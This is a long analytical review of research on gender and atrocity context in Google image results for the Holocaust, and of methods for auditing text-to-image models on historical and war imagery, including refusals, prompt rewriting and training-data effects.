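At the average age, a man's odds of being in an atrocity picture are 1.19 times a woman's. The odds fall with age for both, but faster for men (slope −0.608) than for women (−0.520), although Makhortykh and colleagues call the women's slope steeper. The ratio of men's odds to women's is therefore highest among the young and falls with age. The slopes appear to be per standard deviation of age, or about 12 years. If so, about 87% of male faces and 84% of female faces aged around 16 are in atrocity pictures, and the two shares meet at a little over 50% in the early fifties. In the gender model, atrocity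 pictures are also associated with men, since the odds that an adult face is a woman's are 14% lower in them than in other pictures.

A gap of three percentage points is hardly visible to someone looking at a page of results, but its direction matters for the interpretation. The paper's coefficients suggest that women appear slightly more often than men outside the camps, perhaps in portraits from before the war or as survivors after it. The paper's description of the result instead suggests that Google singles out young women as images of suffering.

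The older a face looks, the less likely it is to appear in a picture with an atrocity context. This also undermines the description of the typical victim as an older man in such a context. Many of the oldest faces presumably belong to survivors, relatives and officials photographed long after the war.

### From Italy to Israel

The share of women among adult faces varied little between countries, but the share of faces in atrocity pictures varied widely. Differences between countries accounted for only about 1% of the variation in gender, compared with 21% of the variation in atrocity context. Based on the models' estimates, women would make up between about a third and just under half of adult faces in most countries, while the share of faces in atrocity pictures could range from a third to 95%.

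Results varied widely between individual searches. Nearly all the results for Italian queries from Italy showed atrocity context, but fewer than half did for Serbian and Hebrew queries. All the images for Hebrew queries from Israel contained people, compared with fewer than 60% in Sweden and Croatia, where the rest presumably included memorials, buildings and documents. Each of these figures comes from about 100 images, and half of Sweden's come from the doubtful ".htm" query, but the difference in atrocity context between Italy and Israel is too large to be explained by a few images.

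Every picture in the Hebrew results shows people, and most are set outside the camps. This looks like what the museums have been aiming for, but the pictures might also be of ministers laying wreaths, because the labels don't distinguish between the two.

The team mostly failed to explain the differences between countries. The number of memorial sites in a country had almost no correlation with the share of images containing people (r = −0.07) or the share showing atrocity (r ≈ −0.03).

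Countries with more victims tended to have a smaller share of images containing people (r = −0.41, p = 0.015), the opposite of what the fourth hypothesis predicted. The correlation accounts for about 17% of the variation in that share between countries. It was one of four such tests, and it would have narrowly missed significance under the correction that the team applied to the facial expressions, which would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

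The victim counts also have gaps. The team took them from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's page *Jewish Losses during the Holocaust*, which has no entry for 14 of the 35 countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel. The page lists Bulgaria's deaths as unknown and gives a single total for the Soviet Union, although the audit treats Belarus, Russia and Ukraine separately. The correlation covers all 35 countries, so the team must have filled these gaps, probably with zeros in most cases, but the paper does not explain how.

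If so, the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between countries where the Holocaust took place and countries where it did not. Makhortykh and colleagues note that the unaffected countries seemed to have more images with people, and more with women. There was no link with memorial sites, so the results don't support the explanation that websites in the affected countries show more pictures of local monuments and former camps. Sweden does not fit the pattern, because it has no entry in the museum's list but few people in its results.

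The sixth hypothesis also failed. The share of women had almost no correlation with a country's score on the 2024 gender equality index (r of about 0.06), whereas the earlier study of searches for "person" found more men in the results of more unequal countries. The study of parliaments also found that image results followed local conditions: countries with more women in the lower chamber tended to have more women in the results (r = 0.38), and the correlation was stronger for upper chambers (r = 0.57).

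The difference most likely comes from the supply of pictures. Each country has photographs of its own parliament, but websites everywhere share a much smaller and older stock of photographs of Holocaust victims. A country's gender equality today has no influence on whom photographers photographed in 1945. The share of women also varied so little between countries that there was not much for the index to explain.

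### Victims, guards and politicians

Makhortykh and colleagues list as their first limitation that they did not check which images show Holocaust victims. The faces they counted may include guards, liberating soldiers, historians and politicians giving speeches. They had good reason to expect such pictures, since their 2021 audit of six search engines had found that commemoration was one of the two most common themes and that some images were unrelated to the Holocaust.

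This matters most for the finding about gender. If about one adult face in five belonged to a man who was not a victim, half of the victims on those pages would be women. That is a large share, but it is conceivable, because about a quarter of all the faces were in pictures that did not show atrocities, and photographs of arrests and deportations often include the men carrying them out. Women who were not victims, such as survivors' relatives, visitors and guards, would shift the balance the other way, and nobody has counted either group. The audit therefore supports the claim that Rekognition classified most of the faces on these pages as male, but it leaves open whether most of the victims shown are men.

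The paper's reply is that guards and politicians would still shape how users imagine victimhood. That may be true for someone glancing down a page of small pictures, but a user who stops to look at a photograph of an SS man and a prisoner will not usually confuse the two.

They also worry that the results hide crimes committed specifically against women. They may well be right, but the audit can't confirm this because it recorded genders, ages, expressions and settings, and none of these labels identifies such a crime. A page could show women in half its pictures and still contain nothing about forced sterilisation or sexual violence.

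Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that their expectations failed because Google may draw more on museums that show few women than on the press tradition of using women as symbols. Google also draws on news sites that follow neither pattern. They add that search engines have tended to favour men for other neutral queries, although the 2021 audit of four engines found Google's results for "person" about evenly balanced. They conclude more broadly that Google "produces its own aesthetics of Holocaust victimhood".

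Supporting that claim would require knowing which pictures Google had to choose from. The team could have run Rekognition and Aya Vision on a large sample of captioned photographs from museum collections and news sites, then compared the results with Google's. Without that comparison, the 40% could come either from a ranking that favours pictures of men or from photographers having taken more pictures of men.

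## How does a generated image differ from a retrieved one?

Researchers can compare Google's image search results with the photographs available to its search engine. A text-to-image model instead makes each picture on request, so most steps of an image audit have to change.

### Nobody in the picture

Makhortykh and his colleagues checked search results for "Holocaust" against a museum's collections and established that some of the photographs showed other events. An auditor can't look up a generated figure this way, because no real person was photographed. For the same reason, the question of whether the person in the picture was really a victim has no answer. A historian can still catch historical errors in the image, such as the wrong badge on a uniform.

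The auditor can instead check which visual signs, such as striped uniforms, shaved heads or barbed wire, appear when the prompt contains the word "victim". Unlike a photograph, a generated picture has no caption recording what later happened to the person shown, only its prompt. If a model responds to "Holocaust victim" with a smiling girl in a 1930s dress, the auditor can't tell whether the word "victim" had no effect on the image or the model produced the kind of portrait that museums now prefer.

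Gender labels are simpler to check for a generated image than for a retrieved photograph. If software labels a photographed woman with a shaved head as a man, it is wrong about a real person. A generated figure has no gender apart from the one viewers perceive, so the only test of a label is whether viewers agree with it.

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, usually one that appeared many times in the training data. This may happen with the few Holocaust photographs that many websites have copied. A reverse image search can find some of these near-copies, which the auditor should report separately because, unlike most generated images, they show real people.

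### No top 50

A search engine returns a ranked list of images, and an auditor can save the top 50. For a given prompt and settings, a text-to-image model instead defines a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible images, and each request draws one. The auditor therefore has to estimate the share of women from a sample.

Suppose every picture shows one person and 40% of the pictures a model would make for some prompt show a woman. The standard error of the share in a sample of n pictures is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n). With 50 pictures, that is about 7 percentage points, so 95% of such samples would contain between roughly 26% and 54% women. An auditor with one of these samples could not reliably tell the model from one that shows women half the time. With 400 pictures, the range narrows to roughly 35% to 45%.

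Sampling a model is in one respect easier than sampling search results, because images made from separate random seeds are independent draws, whereas the same photograph can appear in Google's results for dozens of countries. However, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the product's "thinking mode" can make several images from a single prompt. If the software plans them as a set, it may vary the people across them, and the images would then not be independent draws. According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the documentation for its image models, the newer models similarly generate up to two interim images to test the composition. An auditor of such a product is therefore sampling the whole process, including any planning and revision.

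The same share of pictures showing women also affects search users and model users differently. If 20 of the 50 search results on a page show women, everyone who looks through the page sees some. But three in five users who ask a model for a single illustration see no women when 40% of its pictures include them.

Search results change as websites change, but an open-weight model stays the same. With the same seed, settings and software, it will produce practically the same picture next year, so another researcher can repeat an audit almost exactly. A company can replace a hosted model at any time. In *“Platform Realism”. AI Image Synthesis and the Rise of Generic Visual Content*, the media scholar Roland Meyer gave the commercial image generator Midjourney the prompt "family" in March 2023 and again in June, after the company had changed versions. The families were ethnically mixed in March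 and white in June. He shows only a few pictures, but the difference suggests that an audit of a hosted model needs to record the version and the date.

### Requests that fail

Google returned images for every query in the 2025 audit, but an image generator may return nothing. OpenAI's software first screens each prompt and refuses it if it appears to break the company's rules. A second model then checks the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image, which it can block before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the version released in September 2026, describes the same checks and reports that about a sixth of test prompts designed to produce forbidden violent images ended in a block.

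A filter that checks finished images can badly distort an audit. Suppose a model would put 60 of 100 pictures in atrocity context, and the filter blocks half of those 60. The auditor receives 70 pictures, and 30 of them (43%) show atrocity context. An auditor who ignored the 30 blocked pictures would wrongly conclude that the model mostly generates gentler scenes. The share of women would also shift if the filter were stricter about women's bodies than men's. An audit should therefore report refusals. If the product doesn't reveal the stage at which it refused a request, the auditor can't infer what the model would have generated.

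Quiet changes to a request are harder to notice because the user still gets a picture. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn a forbidden request into a permitted one and carry it out. When OpenAI tested prompts designed to break its rules, 22.0% of the images made in standard mode violated its policy, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to this training. An auditor who asked for prisoners in a barracks and received people in a plain room might record a bias towards mild settings when the product had changed the request.

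### Requests that change on the way

Many products also rewrite ordinary prompts. Meyer describes how ChatGPT did this for DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier image model. When a user asked for a picture, the chatbot wrote longer, more specific prompts and sent those to DALL-E. It might add a picnic and a mention of diversity to a request for a "family". OpenAI introduced the technique in 2022, after critics objected that its model treated white people as the norm.

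The mechanism became notorious in early 2024, when Google's Gemini gave users who asked for historical figures pictures of female popes, Asian Vikings and black Nazis. Google suspended the feature. Meyer points out that the pictures probably matched altered versions of the users' prompts.

Prompt rewriting can undermine a neutral query, because a language model may determine who appears before the image model starts. An auditor types "a Holocaust victim", and the language model passes on something like "an elderly man in a striped uniform behind barbed wire, black-and-white photograph". That text sets the gender, age and atrocity context. Two products built on the same image model could therefore give opposite results, and a company could change the share of women overnight by editing the rewriting instructions, without retraining anything. Search engines also alter queries, for instance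 by correcting spelling, but they don't normally need to specify what the victim looks like.

The auditor can separate the two steps if the product reveals the rewritten prompt. They can measure the language model's contribution by counting how often the rewritten prompts mention a man or a woman, and the image model's by sending it the original wording directly, where the company allows this. Google lets developers inspect the text and interim images that its newer models produce before the final picture, but they cannot switch this step off through its programming interface, so they have no images made without it for comparison.

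### Where a bias comes from

An auditor can sort image search results by source page and see whether the images of men come mostly from museums, newspapers or Wikipedia. Makhortykh and colleagues observed in *Shall androids dream of genocides?* that generation breaks this link between an item and its source.

Some tracing is possible when the training data are public. Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models, was trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion image-text pairs from the web. In Cybernetic Forests' essay *The Hypothetical Image*, an artist who works with these tools describes giving Midjourney the prompt "seance of the digital archive" and getting a girl in front of a pile of photographs. A search of LAION-5B showed that the images associated with "archives" included portraits of people killed in the Holocaust and snapshots of German soldiers on holiday with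 their families. The artist argues that the generated picture fuses victims and perpetrators into "new, shared bodies".

That is too much to conclude from the search, which shows what was available under one word but not which images influenced this picture. Thousands of portraits that have nothing to do with archives may have influenced the girl's face more. An auditor could more usefully count the women in the collection's pictures captioned as Holocaust victims and compare their share with the share in the model's images. Even then, the model may also have learned from pictures captioned "prisoner" or "1944", or from films. To establish the cause, someone would have to change the training data and retrain the model, which few outsiders can afford.

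Generated images also depend on how developers filter the training data. Meyer describes LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B selected using a neural network's predictions of how attractive people would find each image. Most of the ratings used to train this network came from a small group of men in the United States and Europe. Watercolours of exotic streets and portraits of conventionally attractive young white women scored highest. A crooked photograph that Mendel Grossman took through a hole in his coat would presumably score poorly.

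Outsiders know less about the training data of closed models. OpenAI describes its data only as public material from the internet, material from partners, and material from users and its own staff. It also uses classifiers to reduce "harmful or sensitive content". These might remove photographs of corpses before training begins, but OpenAI does not say whether they do. If they do, the model could show little atrocity context because of this filtering rather than because of how websites depict victims.

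Deleting a picture from the web affects search engines sooner than it affects text-to-image models. Nickl, in *False Heroes and a Disappearing Soldier*, reports Meyer's concern about the 26,000 photographs that the Pentagon flagged for removal from US military websites in 2025, one of which shows the first American woman to become an infantry soldier. A search engine stops returning a deleted picture once its crawler finds the page gone, unless copies survive elsewhere. A model already trained on the picture does not change, and only later models will be trained without it.

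### Generic pastness

Meyer also argues that generated pictures of the past have a generic "pastness". He takes the word from the literary theorist Fredric Jameson, who used it for a sense of history that comes from period style and has little to do with documented events. Meyer argues that a picture in the visual style of the 1940s may draw on documentary photographs, but also on staged magazine pictures, film noir, Hollywood films of the 1980s and video games. The model can reproduce the film grain and the hairstyles without referring to any particular place or day.

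Meyer traces it partly to the way these systems match words with pictures. In his account, a prompt works like a search command, and each round of noise removal brings the picture closer to the words. A striped uniform fits the words "Holocaust victim" far better than a pre-war family portrait does. If he is right, models should therefore show atrocity context at least as often as Google did. Safety filters reduce such content, so open-weight models without filters are a better test of his account.

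Generic pastness also hides gaps in the record. An auditor could see that Sobibor and Chelmno were missing from the 2020 search results, but a model will generate pictures of either camp. DSI's *How Generative AI Is Changing Our Picture of the Past*, which introduces one of Meyer's columns, calls the images that fill such gaps "plausible, polished and invented". An auditor could test this by naming different camps in otherwise identical prompts and checking whether the pictures all look like Auschwitz.

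Meyer also calls image generators "cliché amplifiers", a phrase that appears in the title of DIZH's *AI image generators are nostalgia machines and cliché amplifiers*, a summary of an interview with him. A model amplifies a cliché when it exaggerates an imbalance in its training pictures. For example, if women make up 40% of the victims in the training pictures, a model whose generated victims are also 40% women has only reproduced the imbalance, while one whose generated victims are 15% women has amplified it.

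The way many diffusion models follow prompts gives a technical reason to expect them to amplify imbalances in their training data. At each step, they estimate the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerate the difference between the two estimates. This makes the pictures fit the prompt more closely but vary less. If a male prisoner is the most common match for "Holocaust victim", the share of men in the generated pictures could rise above their share in the training data. Meyer's evidence consists of examples and an account of how the systems work, and he does not compare shares before and after training.

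### The perpetrator's viewpoint

Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann, an associate professor of communication at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applied Meyer's ideas to Holocaust pictures in an article for The Jerusalem Post. His main example is a picture from Facebook, very probably AI-generated, of a nurse carrying a smiling young woman between barbed-wire fences. The caption places the scene in Ravensbrück, but the setting looks nothing like the camp. He finds the picture too sharp and symmetrical, and says it lacks the accidents, and even the propagandistic staging, of many authentic photographs. He concludes that the "perpetrator perspective" of Nazi photographs "simply cannot be generated by AI".

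If the claim is about how a picture can look, it is probably wrong. Perpetrators' photographs are common on the web, and a user can prompt a model for a view from above a crowded railway platform, with officers in focus and the new arrivals blurred behind them. Meyer himself thinks that models excel at imitating the visual flaws of old media. Ebbrecht-Hartmann reports no attempt to generate such a picture. Researchers could test the claim by mixing SS photographs with generated imitations and asking historians to tell them apart. They should use an open-weight model, because a commercial product might refuse to imitate an SS photographer, and a refusal would not show what the model can draw.

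The claim is true as a claim about evidence. The Auschwitz Album records where SS photographers stood and whom they chose to photograph, while a generated picture records no such choice. But a model cannot generate the viewpoint of Grossman or of an American soldier at a liberated camp either, so the limitation is not specific to perpetrators.

Ebbrecht-Hartmann may still be right about what models do when the prompt specifies no viewpoint, although one picture from Facebook is weak evidence. Models may also reproduce the perpetrators' viewpoint too easily. A model trained largely on their photographs could reproduce their conventions, such as showing prisoners from a distance as an anonymous mass. Someone who looks at the Auschwitz Album can find out that the SS took the pictures and allow for that, but a generated picture comes with no such information. An auditor checking for the perpetrators'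 viewpoint would have to record the camera's height and distance as well as who appears.

### Generated pictures in search results

The first audits of searches for "Holocaust", in 2020 and 2021, took place before companies began releasing the popular image generators to the public in 2022. Since then, generated pictures have spread across the sites that search engines index. Cybernetic Forests found Adobe selling a generated picture of a "Palestinian refugee" as a stock photograph in October 2023. Invented Holocaust scenes circulate on social media, and Ebbrecht-Hartmann worries in The Jerusalem Post that they will become historical reference points.

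Neither writer counts how many generated pictures appear in image search results, and a picture that is popular on Facebook might not appear there. The 2025 audit's totals would have included any generated pictures among Google's results.

A search audit now has to label where each picture came from. Not finding a picture in an archive is weak evidence that a model made it, because many authentic photographs are not online. A detected watermark is good evidence. Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to every image from its Nano Banana models, and OpenAI now uses it too, along with C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin. A picture without these marks may still be generated, because people who run open-weight models can leave out the watermark, and taking a screenshot removes metadata.

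Generated images also end up in the training data of later models. Meyer cites researchers who call this an "autophagous", or self-consuming, loop, in which the flaws of one generation of models grow in the next. If a model shows too few women, later models could show even fewer. Auditors are also likely to compare a model's images with Google's current results for the same words, but some of those results might come from similar models, which would spoil the comparison. Image search audits from before 2022 don't have this problem, but those that covered the Holocaust did not record gender.

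### Products that search before they draw

The line also blurs in the other direction, because some image products consult the web before making a picture. Two of the largest makers, OpenAI and Google, describe this in their own documents:

| Product in 2026 | Documented use of the web |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode | Live web search; OpenAI does not specify whether pictures found online reach the image model |
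| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | The system card does not mention web search |
| Nano Banana 2 | Web search and, if the developer switches it on, image search, though not for people |
| Nano Banana Pro | Web search, without passing on any pictures it finds |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | No search |

A later edition of Google's *Nano Banana image generation* adds Nano Banana 2.1, recommends it for new projects and lists better use of Google Search among its improvements.

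Image search in Nano Banana 2 comes closest to combining retrieval and generation. The model searches the web for pictures and uses them as visual references for the image it generates. The Decoder reported at launch that the feature was available only to developers through the programming interface, not in the Gemini app. An audit run through that interface with image search on would therefore have tested a feature that ordinary users of the app did not have.

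Google does not explain how it excludes people from the retrieved images, but if the exclusion works, the model cannot fetch a photograph of a prisoner. It might still fetch one of a barracks, a fence or a memorial. The people in the generated image would then come from what the model learned in training, while the setting could come from current web images. Atrocity context could therefore change with the search results even if the share of women stayed the same.

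Search also makes generated images partly traceable. With image search on, Google returns the queries the model used and links to the pictures it found and their source pages. An auditor can save these and run each prompt with search on and off to see how search changes the images. But with search on, the precautions used in search audits also apply, including simultaneous requests and control of location, because the generated images may depend on what the search finds at that moment.

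Users can also supply a source image. The newer Nano Banana models accept up to 14 reference images, so someone can upload a photograph from the Auschwitz Album and ask for the same scene in colour or from another angle. The generated image is then based on a photograph of real people, and an audit that uses only written prompts will miss such images.

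## What have tests of generated war and atrocity images found?

Researchers have tested image generators on concentration camps and on Russia's war against Ukraine. The pictures showed little death or injury, and some products refused to make any. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of both perceived gender and atrocity context in generated images of historical victims. The closest evidence comes from a small test of camp scenes in late 2023, two larger tests of war scenes in 2024, and a count of AI-made Facebook posts about the camps in the summer of 2026. Developers have released newer models since the first three, so those results describe older models.

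### Camps with and without guards

In late 2023, three researchers at democ., a German organisation that studies antisemitism and extremism, tried 20 prompts on each of eight commercial image generators. They published the results in January 2024 as a chapter of *The Fragility of Freedom* (Bricman, Jikeli and colleagues, 2024), a collection about online Holocaust denial. Adobe Firefly, Midjourney and DALL-E 3 (through ChatGPT) blocked every prompt that referred to the Holocaust or Nazi Germany, even indirectly. DeepAI and Craiyon made pictures too poor to analyse. Bing, Runway and Stable Diffusion XL accepted most prompts, but Bing tightened its rules during the study, so the analysis mostly covers Runway and Stable Diffusion XL.

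When the researchers asked for a "German concentration camp between 1933 and 1945", Runway and Stable Diffusion both made black-and-white pictures with the grain of old photographs, although neither feature was in the prompt. Inmates, most of them without faces, stand or walk on a road between barracks towards a watchtower, and there are no guards in any of the pictures.

The researchers thought the composition came from a well-known photograph of the gatehouse at Auschwitz-Birkenau, which Stanisław Mucha took for the Soviet Union in 1945. In his picture, railway tracks run straight to a gate in the centre. It shows no people or barracks, so the models would have had to add both. The researchers note that visitors have photographed the same view many times and posted their pictures on Instagram and Flickr, and that some of these may be in the training data.

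The likeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers picked generated images that resembled iconic Holocaust photographs, then kept the most photorealistic ones with the fewest flaws. They would have excluded a picture that looked nothing like Birkenau, and they don't report how many images they discarded.

The faces may also be missing because image models of that period often drew small, distant faces badly. The researchers noticed distorted faces and legs when they looked closely. Whatever the cause, such pictures would be awkward for an audit because they clearly show atrocity context, but software that labels gender from faces could label hardly anyone in them.

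In a second part of the study, the researchers found that some generators would also make pictures that trivialise or mock the Holocaust.

The most recent figures come from the Neuengamme concentration camp memorial in Hamburg. In August 2026, Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history") analysed 100 AI-made Facebook posts about concentration camps, 50 pictures and 50 videos, all dated between 1 June and 7 August that year.

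| What the post shows | Share of the 100 posts |
|---|---|
| Prisoners in striped clothing | 81% |
| Barbed wire or fences | 69% |
| Barracks from outside | 65% |
| Perpetrators | 41% |
| Allied soldiers or other liberators | 40% |
| A portrait of a single prisoner | 30% |
| A focus on prisoners who are minors | 24% |
| Prisoners as a faceless mass | 19% |
| Dead or badly injured prisoners | 11% |

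Perpetrators appear in about two fifths of these posts and are armed in half of those. So image generators do not always leave perpetrators out, even though the 2023 images showed empty watchtowers. Possin also found many scenes of prisoners helping one another (33%) or gratefully receiving help from their liberators (28%). He concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down.

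Possin's percentages describe what people posted, not what a model makes from a neutral prompt. Almost all the prompts are unknown. Someone who wanted a story about a brave prisoner and a cruel guard presumably asked for one, looked at several attempts and posted the best. He suggests that the scarcity of corpses may reflect respect for the dead or the platform's rules on violence.

The sample isn't random either. Possin started with searches for Neuengamme, then added posts that Facebook suggested and results from general searches for concentration camps. He tried not to take too many posts from one account, although one still supplied 12. About 40% of the posts had no label, watermark or prominent comment identifying them as AI-made, so he seems to have included them on his own judgement. He describes the work as exploratory, and he did not count women and men.

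### Soldiers and ruins

The two tests of war pictures are more systematic. For *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war* (2025), Laba, Roman and Parmelee sent 23 prompts about the Russia-Ukraine war to Midjourney 6.1, Adobe Firefly Image 3 and Stable Diffusion on 29 August 2024. Seven prompts were meant to be neutral, such as "Depict a scene from the Russia-Ukraine war", seven took a Ukrainian perspective, seven took a Russian one, and two asked for things like a film poster. They collected 200 images.

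People appear in 156 of the images, and 103 of those (66%) show soldiers. Laba and colleagues describe the soldiers as mostly male, adult and conventionally attractive, looking stoically at the destruction. Two coders agreed on a scheme that recorded the dominant gender in each picture, but Laba and colleagues don't report the numbers, only that women and men were more evenly balanced on the imagined posters and book covers.

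The paper's main conclusion is that the generators present a "sanitised" war, usually leaving out death, injury and the suffering of children and refugees. The paper did not measure this, though it may well be true. The coders recorded 11 features of each picture, including the setting, emotional tone and dominant age, but not whether anybody was dead or hurt. The paper also gives no count of pictures showing death or injury, so a reader can't tell whether there were none or a handful.

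"Sanitised" also implies a comparison, and Laba and colleagues compare the generated pictures with press photographs, which they say often show the dead and wounded. The earlier research they cite supports this for some conflicts but not for the war in Ukraine. A third of the Twitter pictures of a 2018 terrorist attack in Pakistan showed death, but Fernández-Castrillo and Ramos found dead or wounded people in only 1–2% of the images on Russian and Ukrainian news sites. At that rate, two to four of 200 pictures would show them, so a model that copied this coverage perfectly would look almost as sanitised as the ones in the test.

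The frequency of ruins fits the same explanation. Destruction was the setting of 35.5% of the generated images. Young and Omosun found rubble in the background of 33% of the New York Times's photographs of the war and 42% of The Guardian's, but only 14% in a Ukrainian outlet and 2% in a Russian one. The categories aren't identical, but the generated images showed destruction about as often as the Western newspapers' photographs did.

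Laba and colleagues also suggest that sanitised pictures could desensitise viewers and make them less willing to help victims. This is an odd use of the research on desensitisation, which concerns people who have seen a lot of violence. The researchers did not show the pictures to any viewers, so the claim remains a guess.

Some of the paper's percentages don't match its counts. Of 200 images, it lists 73 with an undefined emotional tone as 39.5% and 12 peaceful ones as 3%, but those counts would be 36.5% and 6%. Either the counts or the percentages could be right, since the counts add up to 200 and the percentages to 100. The difference is only six images in each category, and sombre images are the largest group either way (87, or 43.5%). Some comparisons also rely on very few images, which is a bigger concern. The paper reports that 75% of Midjourney's images for one neutral prompt showed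 active combat, which apparently means three images out of four.

### Photographs of cities

In the first half of March 2024, Makhortykh and Bareikytė compared Midjourney with Kandinsky, an image model from the Russian bank Sber, for *Generic visuality of war?* (2025). Their prompts were variations of one sentence, which asked for a "professional photo" of a named Ukrainian city under attack, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. The NATO scenes are fictional, and the researchers included them because the training data might contain Kremlin disinformation about NATO. The 41 cities, three conditions and two actors gave 246 possible prompts for each model, although the paper's appendix lists only 40 cities.

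Both models mostly showed ruined buildings. Kandinsky's second most common element was religious symbols, usually Orthodox churches, while Midjourney's was combat, followed by living people. Neither model showed people often, and Makhortykh and Bareikytė conclude that the victims and perpetrators of the violence remained largely invisible. They report few or no graphic images. In one place they write that there were none, and in another that Kandinsky made a few pictures of dead people for prompts about Russian occupation.

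The prompt probably explains much of this. It asks for a photograph of a city, and a photographer given the same instructions might also photograph buildings. In the test by Laba and colleagues, many prompts asked for a scene, a national leader or the resilience of a people, and 78% of the images contained at least one person. A prompt meant to be neutral can therefore exclude people from the images by not mentioning them.

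Midjourney's images of Mariupol and Popasna, two cities that the Russian army destroyed and then occupied, are the clearest sign of sanitising in either study. Prompts for such cities under Russian occupation produced images of attractive, undamaged streets and Orthodox churches. Prompts that mentioned an attack produced images of combat. The word "occupied" or "attack" seems to have affected the images more than what had happened in the particular city. An auditor could test whether wording has a similar effect on images of historical victims by using "deported", "imprisoned" and "murdered" in otherwise identical prompts.

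Makhortykh and Bareikytė also sorted the pictures by apparent viewpoint into views from above, views from street level, and an in-between group that could have been taken from either a drone or a tall building. Kandinsky nearly always showed the city from above. This was also Midjourney's most common view, but more than 30% of its pictures were from street level. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the high viewpoint from drone footage, which has become a common way of showing this war. They admit that this doesn't explain why Midjourney used street-level views more for an imaginary NATO occupation than for a Russian one.

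Camera height affects an image's mood and also whether auditors can count the women in it. When a scene is shown from a drone's height, people appear as dots, so auditors can't tell which of them are women.

Kandinsky's pictures were mostly grey and gloomy, even when they weren't strictly black and white. Midjourney's were usually bright and sunny, and sometimes showed snow-capped mountains behind cities in the flat south of Ukraine. The words "professional photo" may have contributed to this polished look. Midjourney's pictures of Russian attacks were gloomier, as were most of those involving NATO.

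Camp scenes don't usually seem sunny. Of the 100 Facebook posts Possin examined, 45 showed deep mud and puddles, 13 showed snow, and hardly any showed strong sunshine. He wonders whether the weather comes from the training pictures or from an attempt to make life in the camps look more dramatic.

Makhortykh and Bareikytė warn that random variation makes their comparisons between particular prompts hard to generalise. The broad differences between the two models rest on many cities, so they are more reliable than a finding about one kind of city under one condition.

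### Requests without pictures

Refusals affected the results of all these tests. Laba and colleagues obtained 88 images (44%) from Stable Diffusion, 72 (36%) from Midjourney and only 40 (20%) from Firefly. Firefly was also the one that tended to produce peaceful landscapes. If it had produced similar images for every prompt, the combined results would have shown a milder picture of the war.

Midjourney refused five of the 23 prompts, all about Putin or Zelensky, apparently because of the politicians and not the war. Firefly refused nearly all the neutral prompts and nearly all those from a Russian perspective. The exact number of refusals is unclear because the paper lists eight prompts that Firefly accepted, but Firefly's 40 images would require ten at four images per prompt (the rate that fits Midjourney's total). Stable Diffusion's total has a similar problem, since 23 accepted prompts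 should have produced 92 images, not 88.

Kandinsky generated images for 51% of its prompts. It refused every request for a Russian attack on a Ukrainian city, which made up a sixth of the total, and generated images for roughly 61% of the rest. It also rejected any prompt containing the word "Ukraine", so the researchers had to drop Ukraine as an actor. Makhortykh and Bareikytė found this apparent political censorship inconsistent. Kandinsky refused some requests for cities "liberated" by Russia, which is the Kremlin's term, and accepted some that called the same cities occupied, a description that may be illegal in Russia.

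For the Holocaust, the evidence on refusals is older and mostly anecdotal. Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs the Landecker Digital Memory Lab at the University of Sussex, reported in November 2024 that commercial image generators had surprisingly strict safeguards. Her post, *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education*, includes some pictures from Midjourney, which had blocked the whole subject in a test a year earlier. Computer Weekly's *Researchers say AI fails to describe complexities of Holocaust* reports that a policy briefing from her lab went further, saying that image generators refuse almost every time. Neither source gives the number of attempts.

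In the briefing's example, which is more informative than its estimate, DALL-E produced a wreath, elderly hands and a barbed-wire fence, or something like a ghost in a library. Richardson-Walden thinks the safeguards are better than false pictures, but worries that they make the Holocaust "invisible" to people who rely on such products. A simple count of refusals would record the wreath image as a success, although it shows no victim.

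A product's behaviour can also change quickly. Bing accepted one of the democ. team's prompts on 23 November 2023 and rejected it two weeks later. By then, Bing's image generator ran on DALL-E 3, the same model as ChatGPT, which refused every prompt about the Holocaust. The difference between the two products must have come from the checks that each company had put around the model.

The refusal rates available for current models concern subjects other than war and atrocity. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (September 2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests. The rate was 44.0% for prompts about race and 29.9% for prompts about religion. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on 18 requests, or 0.3%. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, such as one about "Bangladesh's social environment toward women". In an audit of Holocaust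 victims, Nano Banana 2 might refuse a prompt because it mentions Jews, a religious and ethnic group, even if the scene contained no violence.

Refusals make the models' average bias scores in the same benchmark hard to compare. Nano Banana 2's average leaves out the prompts it refused, while the other models' averages include those prompts, so the averages cover different sets of prompts.

Refusal rates can also vary with a prompt's language and country. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in simplified Chinese about China, 66% of those in traditional Chinese about Taiwan, 52% of those in Ukrainian about Ukraine and 50% of those in Russian about Russia. DALL-E 3 refused less than 17% of political prompts for English-speaking countries. Imagen 3, an older Google model, refused nothing. GPT-Image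 refused at most 20% of the prompts in any category, and most often refused those on policing and crime, immigration and politics. Language and country changed together in these prompts, so it is unclear which of the two triggered the refusals.

| Images made or results published | Product | Subject | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 (Bricman and colleagues) | DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, Firefly, Midjourney | Holocaust and Nazi Germany | All prompts |
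| March 2024 (Makhortykh and Bareikytė) | Midjourney | Ukrainian cities at war | No prompts |
| March 2024 (Makhortykh and Bareikytė) | Kandinsky | Ukrainian cities at war | 49% of prompts |
| August 2024 (Laba and colleagues) | Midjourney | Russia-Ukraine war | 5 of 23 prompts |
| August 2024 (Laba and colleagues) | Firefly | Russia-Ukraine war | 13 to 15 of 23 prompts |
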